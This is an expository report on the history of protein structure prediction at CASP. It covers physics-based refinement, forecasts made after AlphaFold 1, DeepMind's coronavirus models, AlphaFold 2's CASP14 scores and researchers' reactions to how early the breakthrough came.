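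A small group of researchers wrote all of these documents. Dill co-wrote the reviews of 2007, 2008 and 2012, commented in *Science*, and helped to assess refinement at CASP8 and CASP9. MacCallum co-wrote the 2012 review and both refinement assessments. Moult and Fidelis co-wrote every CASP overview. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors would be, and none of the texts reports a survey of what ordinary predictors or experimentalists thought.

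Reviews also serve to win support for a field, so their writers have reason to stress both how much it has achieved and how much it has left to do. Dill and MacCallum ended theirs by noting the pressure on science budgets and arguing that "untargeted basic science often pays off in unexpected ways".

### Why physics seemed necessary

The accuracy of methods that relied on known sequences and structures seemed inherently limited, because a template differs from the target in its loops and in the exact packing of its side chains, and predicted contacts fit many arrangements of the atoms. Physics offered a way to work out the remaining details. If a protein's natural structure is its most stable one, as Anfinsen proposed, then a program that calculates the forces between atoms accurately and searches for long enough should find that structure without copying known ones.

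Both conditions were hard to meet. Dill and colleagues noted in 2008 that a folded protein is only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than an unfolded one, while a single hydrogen bond may contribute 1 to 4. Because the fold's stability is a small difference between large totals, small errors matter. If an energy function were off by 0.2 kilocalories per mole for each of 50 interactions, all in the same direction, the total error would be 10 kilocalories per mole, as large as the stability. Dill and colleagues thought the search was an even greater obstacle than the energy function.

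Simulations up to then were impressive physics, but their success at predicting structures was limited. In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated a 36-amino-acid protein fragment for nearly a microsecond and reached a compact shape 4.5 Å from the experimental structure. Three groups later folded a 20-amino-acid peptide to within about 1 Å of its experimental structure. Dill's own group simulated short fragments of a chain, then extended and joined the ones that held together. For eight of nine small proteins of known structure, this method came within about 2.5 Å of the experimental structure. The work took 70 processors six months, or roughly four processor-years per protein.

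The method did less well in a blind test at CASP7, where Dill's group tried it on small targets of 76 to 112 amino acids. On four of them it got the overall shape roughly right, but the error over stretches of more than 40 amino acids averaged 5.9 Å. By 2012, Anton, a specially built supercomputer, had folded 12 small proteins to within 4.5 Å. Dill and MacCallum considered this an important success, but limited to small proteins with simple folds.

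In the CASP7 overview, the CASP organisers reported that the template-free methods which had caused excitement from 2000 seemed to have "run out of steam for the moment". They thought it clear that "more physics must be brought back into modeling". They had invited physicists who studied folding to speak at the conference, and found that these physicists and the CASP community still disagreed about the value of rigorous, large-scale testing.

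Moult and colleagues expressed much weaker support for contact prediction in the same overview. They wrote that they kept the category despite "little sign of progress" because part of the community was convinced that it would make a major contribution in the long run. The gains in contact prediction in 2016 and 2018 proved that part of the community right.

Large investments in physics are limited evidence of what researchers expected from CASP, because much of the work had aims other than predicting a final structure. IBM developed its Blue Gene supercomputer partly to understand folding, and more than a million people registered to lend their home computers to Folding@home, a simulation project at Stanford. In 2008 Dill and his co-authors wrote that physics-based modelling should also explain how proteins move, how they change shape when a drug binds, and how they respond to acidity or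 salt. They described prediction itself as having become "as much a problem of inference and machine learning" as one of physics. A researcher could have expected database methods to win at CASP and still had good reason to spend a career improving energy functions.

Funding and habit also favoured simulation. A laboratory with its own simulation software, staff trained to use it and a grant to pay for both would probably have continued with simulation whatever its members thought of the alternatives.

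In another large programme, the Protein Structure Initiative, laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health determined new structures in bulk. Dill and MacCallum report that one purpose was to inform structure prediction. More structures meant more templates, so the plan made most sense if good models would continue to depend mainly on templates. But biologists would have wanted the new structures even if they hadn't helped prediction.

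### Refinement at CASP from 2008 to 2020

The organisers' decision to add a refinement category at CASP8, in 2008, is better evidence, because they later explained their reasoning. In the CASP14 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that they believed methods based on known sequences and structures would ultimately reach a limit. They thought atomic accuracy would then require physics, or something like it, combined with a search of nearby shapes. They gave this account in hindsight, in 2021, but it fits their 2007 call for more physics.

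A success from Baker's group had made the idea look promising. In *High-resolution structure prediction and the crystallographic phase problem*, Qian, Raman and colleagues (2007) called refining rough models to atomic accuracy "a major challenge". Their method concentrated its search on the parts of a model most likely to be wrong, while the rest relaxed under an all-atom energy function. It could significantly improve models built from NMR data and from the structures of distantly related proteins.

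Baker told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that prediction was now good enough, at least for smaller proteins, to produce more accurate models from experimental data. In "favorable cases", it could give very accurate models from the sequence alone. In *Protein predictions*, a 2007 commentary in *Nature*, the crystallographer Eleanor Dodson called the task dauntingly complex but possible with "colossal computer power" and knowledge of other structures. Baker and Dodson came closer than the reviewers to expecting near-experimental accuracy, but neither said when it might become routine.

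The organisers first held an informal refinement trial called CASPR, in which they asked predictors to improve the best models of seven old targets whose experimental structures were already public. The test became blind at CASP8. Assessors usually chose one of the best models submitted for a target, and participants tried to bring it closer to the experimental structure, which was still secret. According to *Methods for the Refinement of Protein Structure 3D Models*, the organisers discouraged participants from building a new model from other templates, so the test isolated the last step from a good model to an accurate one.

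Moult and colleagues called the first refinement results "very encouraging" because several groups had substantially improved several models. Performance varied widely, though, and nobody yet knew why. Refinement also accounted for only 892 of the 80,560 predictions submitted that year. GDT_TS, CASP's main score, could fail to reflect a real improvement in a model already close to the true structure. *Assessment of the protein-structure refinement category in CASP8* (2009) describes refined models that agreed better with the laboratory data than their starting models did but had a slightly lower GDT_TS.

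Two years later, Maccallum, Pérez and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Assessment of protein structure refinement in CASP9*. They found that the best groups had not improved since CASP8 and that few groups raised any score by a statistically significant margin, though there were too few targets for firm conclusions. Predictors tended to make cautious changes, which avoided damaging good models but ruled out large gains.

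Results then improved and levelled off. According to the CASP13 overview by Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best groups improved 60 to 70% of the models they received in each of the three rounds from 2014 to 2018. That figure does not measure the size of the improvements. Some corrections were large by 2018, including one that moved a helix by 7.5 Å. On 10 to 15% of targets, no group achieved a significant improvement.

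The flat success rate may conceal some progress. Predictors had started to build successful refinement methods into their main programs, so the models supplied for refinement were already partly refined. The organisers called this a Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. They saw modest progress over successive rounds in the three groups that had done consistently well.

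At CASP14, only four refinement methods improved models on average, and none improved much more than half of the models. No refined model approached the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly. The organisers had believed that physics would be essential, but they concluded that the deep-learning results "suggest that assumption was incorrect".

They also suggested why refinement had stalled. The energy functions then in use seemed able to recognise the correct structure, but programs could not cross the energy barriers between a nearly correct model and the correct one in a practical amount of computer time. If so, the reasoning of 2008 was sound in theory, and physics-based methods might have reached atomic accuracy with a much better search. The mistake was to rule out another route. AlphaFold 2 learned from known sequences and structures, the sources that the organisers had expected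 to run out.

It is harder to judge how widely other predictors shared the assumption. The organisers stated only their own views, and a group might have entered the refinement category because it already had simulation software to test.

### Adding laboratory data to predictions

From CASP11 in 2014, the organisers also tested whether a little laboratory data could make up for the weaknesses of prediction. Predictors first submitted a model based on the sequence alone. For some targets, they then received data too sparse to determine a structure and submitted another model. This test made sense if models from sequence alone were going to stay too inaccurate for many purposes for some years. But it is weaker evidence that the organisers expected this than the refinement category is, because laboratories that collect sparse data need modelling to interpret it even when other methods perform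 well.

By 2018, participants could use three main kinds of data. Sparse NMR measurements gave lists of atoms that might be close together. Small-angle X-ray scattering (SAXS) indicated a protein's overall shape in solution. Chemical cross-linking used a reagent to join nearby amino acids and mass spectrometry to identify the joined pairs, which set a loose limit on the distance between them.

Assisted models, which used the data, were seldom more accurate than the best models made without them. For NMR, the organisers had simulated data on 12 proteins or domains and real data on one. Most assisted models were about as accurate as the best unassisted ones, although one was more than 30 GDT_TS points better. For the protein with real data, several groups had already made very accurate models from the sequence alone, and the assisted models were worse. The organisers obtained SAXS data for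 11 targets, and the best assisted model did not beat the best unassisted one on any of them. The cross-linking data were often misleading, as between 27% and 47% of the links appeared to conflict with the crystal structures.

These comparisons are a poor test of the data's value, because few predictors took part and, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, nobody combined the measurements with the newest contact and deep-learning methods. In effect, older methods with laboratory data were being compared with newer methods without it, and the newer methods usually did better. The organisers still expected to offer more data at CASP14, but they had to drop the category when the Covid-19 pandemic closed most of the laboratories that would have supplied it. CASP14 therefore provided no direct comparison between AlphaFold 2 and models built with experimental help.

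## Forecasts made between AlphaFold 1 and CASP14

AlphaFold 1's success in December 2018 led a few people to write forecasts. Over the following two years, only AlQuraishi published an estimate of his own that gave both a score and a date. He thought free-modelling predictions might reach a mean GDT_TS of about 85 by 2022 if the recent trend continued. Other writers built on his estimate or predicted further progress without giving a number. Nobody is known to have written before 30 November 2020 that predictions would reach experimental accuracy at CASP14.

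### AlQuraishi's estimate of December 2018

AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, competed in CASP13 and sat on its deep learning panel. He wrote the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* on his return and thanked Baker, Moult, Xu and several members of DeepMind's team for conversations that shaped much of it. The post is therefore a better guide to informed opinion than most blog posts, but its estimates were his own.

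AlQuraishi based the forecast on the upward trend in mean free-modelling scores. If that trend, including AlphaFold 1's gain, continued for two more rounds, the mean would reach about 85 in 2022. Reaching 85 from AlphaFold 1's score of about 58 requires a gain of 13.5 points per round, which is between the average gain from CASP10 to CASP12 and AlphaFold 1's own gain. At that pace, the mean would be about 72 at CASP14 in 2020, although AlQuraishi gave no figure for that round.

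AlQuraishi saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. Researchers in other branches of machine learning could count on growing datasets, but laboratories were not publishing protein structures at an increasing rate, so he thought waiting would not help. He also suspected that people had left the conference "a bit too optimistic", because the field could gain DeepMind's engineers only once.

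He did think that combining the Xu and Zhang groups' approaches might add about 5 points, half the progress of an average CASP round. He also thought academic groups should be able to improve substantially before long, because he credited much of AlphaFold 1's improvement to simple ideas.

Later in the post, he wrote that predictors could already do very well on perhaps 30% of proteins and reasonably well on another 20%. He thought "something like a solution" for the overall fold was conceivable within about five years, but saw good arguments on either side. Predicting the effect of a mutation, or the structure of a newly designed protein, might be 20 years away, because methods that learn from a family of related proteins reveal little about one particular sequence. Drug design needs accuracy to about 1 Å around the site where the drug binds, and he was unsure whether the field had made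 any detectable progress towards that.

A reader could quote AlQuraishi's post as evidence that a solution was either five or twenty years away. His five-year estimate applied only to predicting the overall fold, and he gave no date for reaching experimental accuracy.

When progress is measured by the stricter GDT_HA score, the projected date depends heavily on the goal. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), the lay blogger automatic-ally read AlQuraishi's chart as showing that AlphaFold 1 had raised the best GDT_HA from 27 to 40, about twice the usual gain. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to a GDT_HA of roughly 70 to 80. At 13 points per round, free modelling would reach 70 in 2024 and 80 in 2026. At half that pace, which was usual before AlphaFold 1, it would reach them in 2028 and 2032.

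### How others used or discounted the result

On 21 December 2018, the same blogger noted that about two more gains the size of AlphaFold 1's would bring the GDT_TS score to 100. The steepest extrapolation from past scores rises at the same pace and passes 90 in 2022. Taken literally, the blogger's remark is the most optimistic statement known from the period. However, the blogger was summarising AlQuraishi's post rather than making a forecast, and added that progress might require revolutionary new insights.

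In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* repeated AlQuraishi's estimate without naming him, but made it more demanding. It said that, at AlphaFold's pace, prediction would take about four years to "reliably achieve 85% gross topology or better" on any protein. AlQuraishi had written about a mean of 85, which a method could reach while still failing badly on some proteins. The post, the blog and the article should count as one estimate, since the other two writers had no separate evidence about the pace of progress.

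Some researchers saw AlphaFold 1 as a smaller advance. AlQuraishi writes that academics at the conference were relieved that DeepMind's ideas were close to their own, and then tended to credit its success to the resources of its parent company, Alphabet. The scores partly supported the view that the advance was small. CASP's ranking rewards a model for standing out from other groups' models of the same target, so it favors an unusual method over good template-based modeling that several groups have matched. Two academic groups had a slightly higher mean GDT_TS than AlphaFold 1 over all 112 domains, at 71.7 and 71.0 against 70.5. Those figures gave little reason to expect DeepMind to pull far ahead by 2020.

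### The forecast AlQuraishi recalled in 2020

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written in December 2020, AlQuraishi described another expectation he had held in 2018 but never published. He had thought that getting all the details right would take another ten years, so most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. He added that he might even have called such accuracy impossible without physics-based methods such as molecular dynamics. Some people on Twitter had quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction of AlphaFold 2's result, but he replied that he "most certainly had not" predicted it.

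The published estimate is stronger evidence than the recalled one. KDnuggets used the figure of 85 in 2019, so AlQuraishi can't have added it after seeing the CASP14 results. He described the late-2020s forecast only after he knew the outcome, which could have distorted his memory in either direction. People often remember having expected an event more than they did, which would make the recalled date too early. But he was also explaining how astonished he was, and a later date makes the surprise greater.

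The 2018 post partly supports his recollection. In it, he wrote that GDT_HA was much further from a solution and that he could see no clear progress towards 1 Å accuracy. The slower of the two GDT_HA lines also leads to 2028 or later, but it covers only free-modelling targets, while his recalled forecast was about most targets, including easier ones with templates.

The exact numbers he recalled are less reliable. In the 2020 post, he recalled expecting a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 for 2022, and elsewhere a median error of 4 Å. By the CASP organisers' rough conversion, 4 Å corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 65, and the 85 he published in 2018 to about 2 Å. The imprecise conversion may explain part of the mismatch. His recollection is good evidence that he thought accurate details were many years away, but weak evidence of the year or score he had in mind.

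He also recalled hearing, shortly before the CASP14 results became widely known, that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He assumed that its median score was about 80. At that score, DeepMind would have achieved in two years what he had expected to take four, as he thought it had done at CASP13. A few days later, he learned that the median was 92.4.

### What CASP's organisers and assessors expected

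CASP organisers Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in their October 2019 overview of CASP13 that predicting the overall fold of a single protein was "essentially solved" if the alignment contained at least a few dozen related sequences. Most protein families had that many known sequences by then. They also wrote that models were "still a long way" from matching the accuracy of X-ray structures and from supporting drug design, but did not say how many years those improvements might take.

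Some models were already better than this suggests. For one free-modelling target of 354 amino acids shown in the overview, the best model placed most of the core within 1 or 2 Å of the experimental structure, with larger errors in the loops. The organisers therefore knew that deep learning could sometimes produce accurate detail without a template, but they had no evidence that it could soon do so routinely.

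They thought deep learning was likely to bring further progress at CASP14, and expected predictors to build on the existing networks. They also reported a widespread expectation that similar methods would help in other areas, by estimating the errors in a model, directing refinement to its worst parts and predicting where proteins touch each other. The large gain at CASP14 instead came in the accuracy of models of single proteins, which had also been the main success of CASP13.

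Two months earlier, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, the assessment of CASP13's hardest targets, had reported that prediction had reached a "new realm" of quality. For several targets of under 150 amino acids, many groups had produced models with a backbone error below 3 Å. The assessors proposed that future assessments also score side chains in models with accurate backbones. This suggests that they expected more such models, but they did not forecast a score or a date.

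In February 2020, the organisers invited groups to take part in CASP14, and boboviz (2020), in *CASP14*, reposted the invitation on the forum of Rosetta@home, a project in which volunteers lend computer time to Baker's laboratory. The organisers saw "clear potential for further progress" and named protein complexes as the area where deep learning might next have a major effect. When a volunteer asked what people expected from the round, nobody offered a number. In April, the project's administrator forecast improvement but did not suggest a leap, writing that a version of trRosetta, a deep-learning program, was clearly better than the laboratory's current public server on medium and hard targets.

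DeepMind released predicted structures of coronavirus proteins in March 2020. In *Computational predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19* (2020), the company described its system as still in development but was confident that it was more accurate than AlphaFold 1, though it did not specify by how much.

| Date | Source | Expectation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* | Mean free-modelling GDT_TS of about 85, if the trend continued | 2022 |
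| December 2018 | AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* | "Something like a solution" for the overall fold conceivable | About 2023 |
| December 2018 | automatic-ally | About two more gains of AlphaFold 1's size before GDT_TS reached 100 | None given |
| July 2019 | KDnuggets | "85% gross topology or better", at AlphaFold's pace | About 2023 |
| August 2019 | *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* | Side chains worth scoring in accurate models | Future rounds |
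| October 2019 | Kryshtafovych and colleagues | Further progress from deep learning likely | CASP14, 2020 |
| October 2019 | Kryshtafovych and colleagues | X-ray accuracy "still a long way" off | None given |
| February 2020 | CASP organisers, reposted by boboviz | "Clear potential for further progress", with complexes perhaps next | None given |
| March 2020 | DeepMind | New system more accurate than AlphaFold 1 | Already achieved |

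### Ten coronavirus proteins

Before CASP14, outsiders could judge DeepMind's new system by its models of six SARS-CoV-2 proteins, all of them difficult to model from templates. Kahn (2020) reports in *DeepMind’s new protein-folding A.I. is already helping in the fight against COVID-19* that the company used AlphaFold 2 before it had fully tested the system. DeepMind posted the models on 4 March, with new versions on 8 April and 4 August. The Francis Crick Institute, a London laboratory that DeepMind had consulted, confirms in *Crick scientists support DeepMind’s effort to make COVID-19 data available* (2020) that researchers had free access to the models.

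CASP started its own exercise the same month. *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment*, by Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, describes it in detail. The organisers analysed 29 of the virus's proteins and chose the ten for which at least part of the sequence had no reliable template. In two rounds, 47 groups submitted more than 3,000 models. DeepMind took part only in the first round, submitting models of six of the ten proteins. The organisers collected the first-round models on 6 April and posted them immediately, according to *CASP-covid*, Kryshtafovych's 2020 slides for the CASP14 conference.

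The organisers had no experimental structures to score the models against, so they asked for help from groups that develop programs to estimate a model's accuracy. Some of these programs check whether each model, taken alone, has the features of a real protein. Others compare all the models of a protein and give higher scores to those that resemble many others, on the assumption that different methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one.

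For most of the proteins, the programs chose more than ten different models as the best. Česlovas Venclovas's group in Vilnius used a new method that pooled the programs' highest-ranked models and selected those most similar to the rest of the pool. On 80 CASP13 targets with known structures, the models it selected had a mean score of 0.622 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.640 for the best models available.

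The first check against experiment came on 17 June 2020, when a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, deposited the structure of a membrane protein called ORF3a. Of the 153 first-round models of the whole protein, only six scored above 40. Five were DeepMind's, with scores from 45 to 59. Michael Feig's group had made the sixth, which scored 42, by trying to refine one of DeepMind's models.

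None of the programs ranked any of DeepMind's five models first. Only one program, from Baker's group, gave first place to a model scoring above 40, and that model was Feig's version. The other programs and the combined method all ranked much less accurate models first. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest in the CASP14 overview that DeepMind's models may have had unusual properties that misled programs examining one model at a time. The problem was simpler for programs that looked for agreement between models, because only six of the 153 models were reasonable and a correct structure looked like an outlier.

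The failure was partial. After CASP14, the organisers repeated the test on the two halves of ORF3a, adding DeepMind's models to the second-round entries. Of the four programs whose results they discuss, three chose a DeepMind model for one half and two did so for the other.

#### How much warning the models gave

By the summer of 2020, anyone could have compared DeepMind's public models of ORF3a with the new experimental structure. The best model scored 59, close to AlphaFold 1's median on free-modelling targets at CASP13. Its two halves scored 74.7 and 63.0 when assessed separately, still well short of experimental accuracy.

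ORF3a was an unusually hard test, however, because it had few known relatives and a fold nobody had seen before. No other group had found the right overall shape without starting from DeepMind's work. In its own comparison, published on 4 August, DeepMind acknowledged that its first-choice model had misplaced the helices that cross the membrane, but reported that its second choice was in "very good agreement" with experiment. It also said that its methods had improved since April and now consistently ranked the better structure first. A forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to expect DeepMind to win CASP14 clearly, but much less reason to expect a median above 90.

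The episode sounded more decisive in Kahn's report, written the day the CASP14 results came out. Kahn reports that the DeepMind scientist Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool looked at the experimental structure of ORF3a and knew at once that AlphaFold 2 had "pretty much nailed it". The model scored 59, which makes that description generous.

Another viral protein, ORF8, provided much stronger evidence, but too late to serve as a warning. DeepMind did not submit a model of it in the spring, and the best of the other groups' 181 models scored 26, which is no better than chance. Almost all of these groups had ignored the signal peptide, a short stretch at the start of the chain that is missing from the finished protein. A 2020 review, *SARS-CoV-2 ORF8 and SARS-CoV ORF8ab*, called the protein "intractable" to computer modelling and listed AlphaFold among the tools that had failed, although ORF8 was not one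 of the six proteins in DeepMind's release. The organisers used ORF8 again as a CASP14 target, without the signal peptide. According to Kryshtafovych, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the runner-up 42.9.

DeepMind was still unsure in the spring, although it had better information than anyone outside. John Jumper, who led the team, told Kahn that internal tests suggested the system was better than the rest of the field. But academic groups had modelled some of the same viral proteins and obtained very different structures, which made Jumper worry that DeepMind was wrong. Before releasing its predictions, the team hurriedly added a measure of confidence for each part of a structure and asked scientists at the Crick whether the structures looked plausible. Jumper, too, gave this account after the success, but it fits DeepMind's cautious wording in March.

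Few experimentalists seem to have looked at the models CASP had collected. The organisers advertised the models on experimentalists' forums and enlisted the crystallographer Randy Read to help. In December, Kryshtafovych reported that the hoped-for interest "did not materialize", and wondered whether biologists had found the data hard to use, had not needed it or had made their own models.

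## What happened at CASP14 and how researchers reacted

The organisers released the CASP14 scores on 30 November 2020, a few hours before the conference opened online. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, and about two thirds of the 96 scored units had a model above 90, the organisers' threshold for experimental accuracy. Two years earlier, AlphaFold 1 had matched X-ray crystallography on only about three of 104 targets, according to *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020).

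### AlphaFold 2's scores

Laboratories supplied 52 structures in time for the assessment: 42 from X-ray crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and three from NMR. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the trend line for the best models started at about 95 on the easiest targets and fell only to about 85 on the hardest. The case for experimental accuracy was strongest for proteins with known relatives. Every target with an easily found template had a model scoring at least 90, while about 30% of the free-modelling targets had a model above 90 and 75% had one at 80 or more.

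These figures use the best model from any group, which was nearly always AlphaFold 2's. The organisers found only four targets on which another group scored higher. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold 2 as the best on 88 of 97 targets. DeepMind had submitted models for 93, so by this count other groups beat it on about five, close to the organisers' figure.

According to AlQuraishi, half of AlphaFold 2's models had a Cα RMSD below 1.6 Å, and three quarters were below 2.5 Å. For all atoms, including side chains, the figures were 2.1 and 3 Å. *CASP14: what Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold 2 really achieved* (2020), by a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group, used the data on CASP's website and reported a worse result, with a mean RMSD of 3.8 Å and only 36% of models below 2 Å. The two calculations probably covered different parts of the chains, and a single misplaced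 loop or tail can raise an RMSD sharply. AlphaFold 2's mean GDT_TS, given as 88 in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, was lower than its median because of a few bad models.

*Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field's methods, compared several of them on 87 of the targets. It used the TM-score, another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1.

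| Target class | Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Baker group | Zhang server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy template-based | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Hard template-based | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Remote structural relatives only | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Free modelling | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

By this measure, AlphaFold 2 modelled proteins with no detectable relative of known structure as well as the Baker group modelled the easiest targets.

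Only five of AlphaFold 2's models scored below 70. Two were of proteins whose structures came from NMR, and three were of chains that belong to larger complexes. One of the NMR proteins is flexible, and the best models may match one of the shapes it takes. For the other, the best models fitted the NMR distance data better than the experimental structure did. The worst of the three models of chains from complexes was of a protein from a 52-subunit part of a bacterial flagellum, in which each copy swaps part of its fold with a neighbour. Predictors had not been told how the copies fit together.

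Some smaller disagreements may also have come from the experiments. Daniel Rigden, who assessed refinement, examined 105 amino acids in seven targets where the best models differed from the crystal structure. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which could have pushed them out of their natural position. This is suggestive, but the evidence would be stronger if it included the share of all amino acids that lie close to a neighbouring molecule.

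### Checks for easy targets and cheating

On the day of the announcement, AlQuraishi said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that it was possible but unlikely that an unusually easy set of targets had produced the high scores. The organisers then found that the CASP14 targets were harder than those of recent rounds. According to the Oxford student, the free-modelling targets had the poorest available templates of the last four rounds.

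That comparison did not account for how many related sequences each target had, which had strongly affected accuracy in 2016 and 2018. But on the free-modelling targets of CASP14, the best models were no less accurate when the alignment contained few sequences. The other groups scored far lower on the same proteins.

Cheating was harder to rule out statistically. The assessors met online in August 2020, when they knew DeepMind's entry only as group 427. Lupas told Scientific American that he and most others had guessed who it was. According to Lupas and colleagues, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Kahn reports that Moult at first suspected a mistake and wondered whether some structures had already been published or DeepMind had obtained unpublished data.

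Lupas's laboratory could settle the matter with a membrane receptor from an archaeon, a single-celled microbe. The laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out the phases needed to turn the data into a structure, so there was no known structure to leak. The organisers added the protein as target T1100. AlphaFold 2's model gave Lupas's team good enough starting phases to solve the structure in half an hour. When the team compared the models with the finished structure, AlphaFold 2's scored about 80 and the next best about 55. Many of the other models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be useful for molecular replacement.

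DeepMind had worried about a leak a year earlier. On 21 November 2019, according to Kahn, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool tested AlphaFold 2 on about 50 structures newly added to the Protein Data Bank and found many predictions within 1.5 Å. She was certain that some of the proteins had leaked into the training data. The team searched for several days and found no error.

Other laboratories also used the models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count three difficult crystal structures that experimentalists solved with CASP14 models, and one atomic structure built into a blurred cryo-electron microscopy map. Henning Tidow's group had tried for about two years to solve FoxB, a bacterial membrane protein, and succeeded within hours of receiving DeepMind's models. Osnat Herzberg's group found that, in its own structure of a viral protein, it had assigned the rarer of two bond arrangements to the wrong proline,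 and corrected the structure to agree with AlphaFold 2. Proline, an amino acid, adopts this form in only about one in 15 cases. In a later test, Randy Read and colleagues found that all but two of the targets they tried had a model good enough for molecular replacement.

### Progress by other groups

The rest of the field had also improved. Moult told Scientific American that the best other teams typically scored 75 on moderately difficult targets, compared with around 90 for AlphaFold 2. Kahn says the other teams' score had risen 10 points since 2018. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the other groups together had surpassed AlphaFold 1, and automatic servers, several of them open to the public, were about as accurate as the best groups of 2018. DeepMind had not entered a server, but it contributed indirectly to this progress. Kahn credits the improvement to many academic researchers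 taking up deep learning after AlphaFold 1's success, and according to the Oxford student, the Baker and Zhang groups' methods used many of AlphaFold 1's ideas. AlQuraishi told Chemistry World (2020) that his own method, which predicts a structure from a single sequence, had improved too.

Contact prediction was an exception. Its precision did not rise above the 70% reached in 2018, perhaps because groups were now focusing on predicting distances, as the organisers suggest.

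### How far the forecasts missed

Only AlQuraishi's expectations are precise enough to compare with the result. The table includes the one he published in 2018 and three he described in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, after he knew the outcome.

| Expectation | Expected value | Expected date | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean free-modelling GDT_TS (published 2018) | about 85 | 2022 | 84.6 |
| Median Cα RMSD (recalled) | 4 Å | 2022 | 1.6 Å |
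| Most targets above 90 (recalled) | – | late 2020s | about two thirds |
| Median GDT_TS, guessed shortly before CASP14 (recalled) | about 80 | 2020 | 92.4 |

In his published estimate, AlQuraishi predicted AlphaFold 2's score almost exactly, but for 2022 rather than 2020. Kinch and colleagues put the actual score at 84.6, while the trend he had extended would have reached only about 72 in 2020, nearly 13 points lower. The forecasts he later recalled making were further off. The median error was 2.5 times smaller than he had expected for 2022, and most targets passed 90 about seven to nine years earlier than he had expected.

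His last guess is the most revealing because he already knew that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he still put the accuracy too low. He guessed a score of 80, but the actual score was 92.4. That left a gap of 7.6 points to a perfect match, less than half the 20 he had expected. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," he wrote.

AlQuraishi also noted that a median of 4 Å by 2022 looked about right for the second-best group. He had forecast the academic field's progress fairly well but had not foreseen that one team would get so far ahead of it.

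### First reactions

Moult sounded the most astonished of the organisers. *‘The game has changed.’ AI triumphs at protein folding* (Service, 2020) quotes him saying, "I never thought I'd see this in my lifetime." Janet Thornton, a structural biologist who had assessed earlier rounds of CASP, told Scientific American that she had begun to think the problem "would not get solved in my lifetime". Lupas, who assessed CASP14, told the magazine that the result would "change everything". A few months later, he and his colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 1's performance had been more incremental than transformational, and that "no one was, therefore, prepared" for AlphaFold 2.

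Competing predictors had more mixed feelings. AlQuraishi called the result one of the most significant of his lifetime and expected many researchers to leave the field. His group had spent two years on one of the ideas DeepMind used, and he found it painful to be beaten to it. At the conference's last session, a panellist compared the occasion to a child leaving home.

The Oxford student had chosen to study structure prediction for a doctorate believing, like "many others", that something close to a solution would take several more years of work. Three days after the announcement, the student wrote, "I may now need to change topics."

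Experimentalists were impressed but also had questions. Stephen Brohawn, whose laboratory had determined the structure of the coronavirus protein ORF3a, called DeepMind's work "very impressive". Helliwell described an "undoubted breakthrough" in predicting folds. On the Phenix mailing list, Betts (2020), who signed as "an old protein crystallographer", asked whether the advance was really transformational and whether it worked for membrane proteins. It did work for at least some, including T1100 and FoxB.

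### The claim that it came decades early

The best-known statement about the field's expectations comes from Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel Prize-winning structural biologist who was then president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He said the advance "occurred decades before many people in the field would have predicted". The quote first appeared in DeepMind's own announcement on 30 November 2020, and DeepMind also sent it to news sites in a press release. Kahn and Service quoted Ramakrishnan's praise for a "stunning advance" but left out the sentence about decades.

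Ramakrishnan was describing other people's expectations, but he did not say who these people were, how many there were or what accuracy they had in mind. He had made his career determining structures in the laboratory, so he may have been thinking of experimentalists rather than structure predictors. He also made the comment for a company's announcement of its own success, where a cautious remark would have been out of place.

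The claim that high accuracy seemed decades away is still plausible for anyone who relied on the long-run trend in free-modelling scores, which pointed to 2036 or later. But AlQuraishi, who followed the scores closely, recalled expecting high accuracy within about ten years, so the claim does not hold for the whole field.

### How much the reactions prove

Nobody surveyed the field before the result, and the reactions afterwards came from a small group. Lupas appears in DeepMind's announcement and in the reports by Scientific American, Chemistry World, Kahn and Service. Thornton appears in most of the same coverage and in CASP's press release. Journalists look for striking remarks, so they would have been less likely to quote a researcher who had expected steady progress and was only mildly surprised. AlQuraishi asked readers to seek other views, because his earlier post had made him a spokesman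 for a field he had no right to represent.

He ran a Twitter poll in which about 80% of respondents said they were pretty or very excited by AlphaFold 2's accuracy and about 10% were unimpressed. He called the poll very unscientific, and it measured biologists' reactions to the result rather than their earlier expectations.

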